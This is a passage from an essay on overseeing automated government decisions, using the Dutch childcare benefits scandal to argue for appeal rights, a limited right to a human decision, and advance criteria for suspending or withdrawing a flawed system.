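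Banks offers a theory and doesn't measure whether better relationships lead to fewer errors. Colleagues can share prejudices as well as knowledge. An agency could test the idea by giving half its teams a weekly meeting about disputed cases and comparing how many planted errors each half catches.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, parents can claim an allowance that covers part of their childcare costs. From 2013 to 2019 the tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which claims to check, and one of its risk indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. A civil servant reviewed the claims with the highest risk scores but received no information about why those claims had scored high.

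People and rules, rather than the model, caused much of the harm. When staff suspected an agency that arranged childcare, they also investigated whole groups of parents who used it and stopped their payments. Under the authority's reading of the law, parents who couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the costs lost the entire allowance for the year. A family that had received €12,000 and couldn't document €200 of its own share could have to repay the full amount. Early estimates put the number of parents wrongly accused of fraud at about 26,000, and later counts of victims were higher.

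Several institutions had a chance to stop this. Parliament had demanded a tougher approach after a benefit fraud by Bulgarian gangs made the news in 2013. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families and called for compensation. A lawyer inside the tax authority gave similar advice that year, but the authority didn't act on it. The highest court for such cases upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Journalists and a few members of parliament kept asking questions. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and criticised lawmakers and judges as well as the tax authority. The government resigned a month later.

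The scandal supports the case for controlling rules as well as decisions. A reviewer who correctly found that €200 was missing would still have had to apply a ruinous rule. The scandal also suggests that institutions alone are not enough, since the Netherlands had elections, an ombudsman and independent courts throughout. Parents could appeal, but for years judges applied the same rule that the parents needed to challenge. People who could have changed the rule received complaints but for a long time did not act.

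### Somebody to hear the appeal

When elected officials oversee a system only by setting its goal, a person it harms may have nobody who will hear their case. A parent whom the state wrongly accuses of fraud gains little from having voted for those officials. Institutional oversight therefore has to include an appeal that involves more than another official rereading the same file.

In a September 2026 report, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for reviewers who are informed and independent enough to reach their own view. Crick (2026), discussing the report in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

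Appeals have an advantage over routine review because the claimant often has information that isn't in the file. A parent can bring a bank statement that shows the missing payment. The person who hears the appeal must be able to change the result and to ask whether a penalty is out of proportion to the mistake. If a family could lose its home without the money, payments should continue until the appeal is over, even though some fraudsters will then be paid for longer.

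Appeals alone correct few errors if few people use them. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. If 20 of those 100 claimants appeal and 16 succeed, 84 wrong refusals remain. But if 12 of the 16 successful appeals involved the same faulty data, the agency can reopen every refusal that relied on that data, even if the claimant never appealed. The law should require agencies to look for such patterns, because an agency may prefer to settle each appeal quietly.

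People can also complain about the system itself. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act lets affected people complain to market-surveillance authorities and obtain explanations of significant decisions. A complaint may lead the authority to investigate the system, but it doesn't itself reverse a refusal.

Some people claim a stronger right, to have a human make the decision in the first place. Good rules may not satisfy this claim. If what we owe a person is someone who listens and can respond, a more accurate machine doesn't provide it.

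Green cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who argues that a general right to a human decision may be inadvisable and proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. Green also cites Reuben Binns, who argues that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis. The evidence on overrides gives some support to Huq, because many bail judges did worse than the algorithm and a defendant who insisted on a human decision could easily get one of them. Binns's point applies to different cases, such as whether to excuse a missed deadline.

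A general right to a human decision looks too broad. A right to a human decision in cases that depend on ethical judgement, and to a human appeal in the rest, is easier to defend. This narrower right won't satisfy somebody who finds it degrading for a machine to judge them at all, because an appeal comes only after the machine has decided. They would need the option of choosing a human decision beforehand.

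### Changing or withdrawing the system

Officials who have defended a system for years will find reasons to keep it. An agency can make this harder by deciding in advance what result would force a change. Suppose 30% of appeals normally succeed. If that rate stayed the same, 12 or more appeals in a batch of 20 would succeed only about once in 200 batches. The agency could rule that after such a batch, no more refusals may rely on the system until someone outside the team that runs it has found the cause.

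Such a rule is credible only if the agency can manage without the system for a while. It needs staff who still decide some cases by hand, and a contract that lets it stop without paying the supplier a large penalty. These precautions cost money every year, even though the agency won't need them in most years.

Switching off a system leaves its old decisions in force. The Dutch government offered recognised victims of the childcare scandal at least €30,000 each, but identifying them and establishing what each had lost took years. An agency should therefore record which version of the system and which rules affected each decision, so that it can find the people it has to repay.
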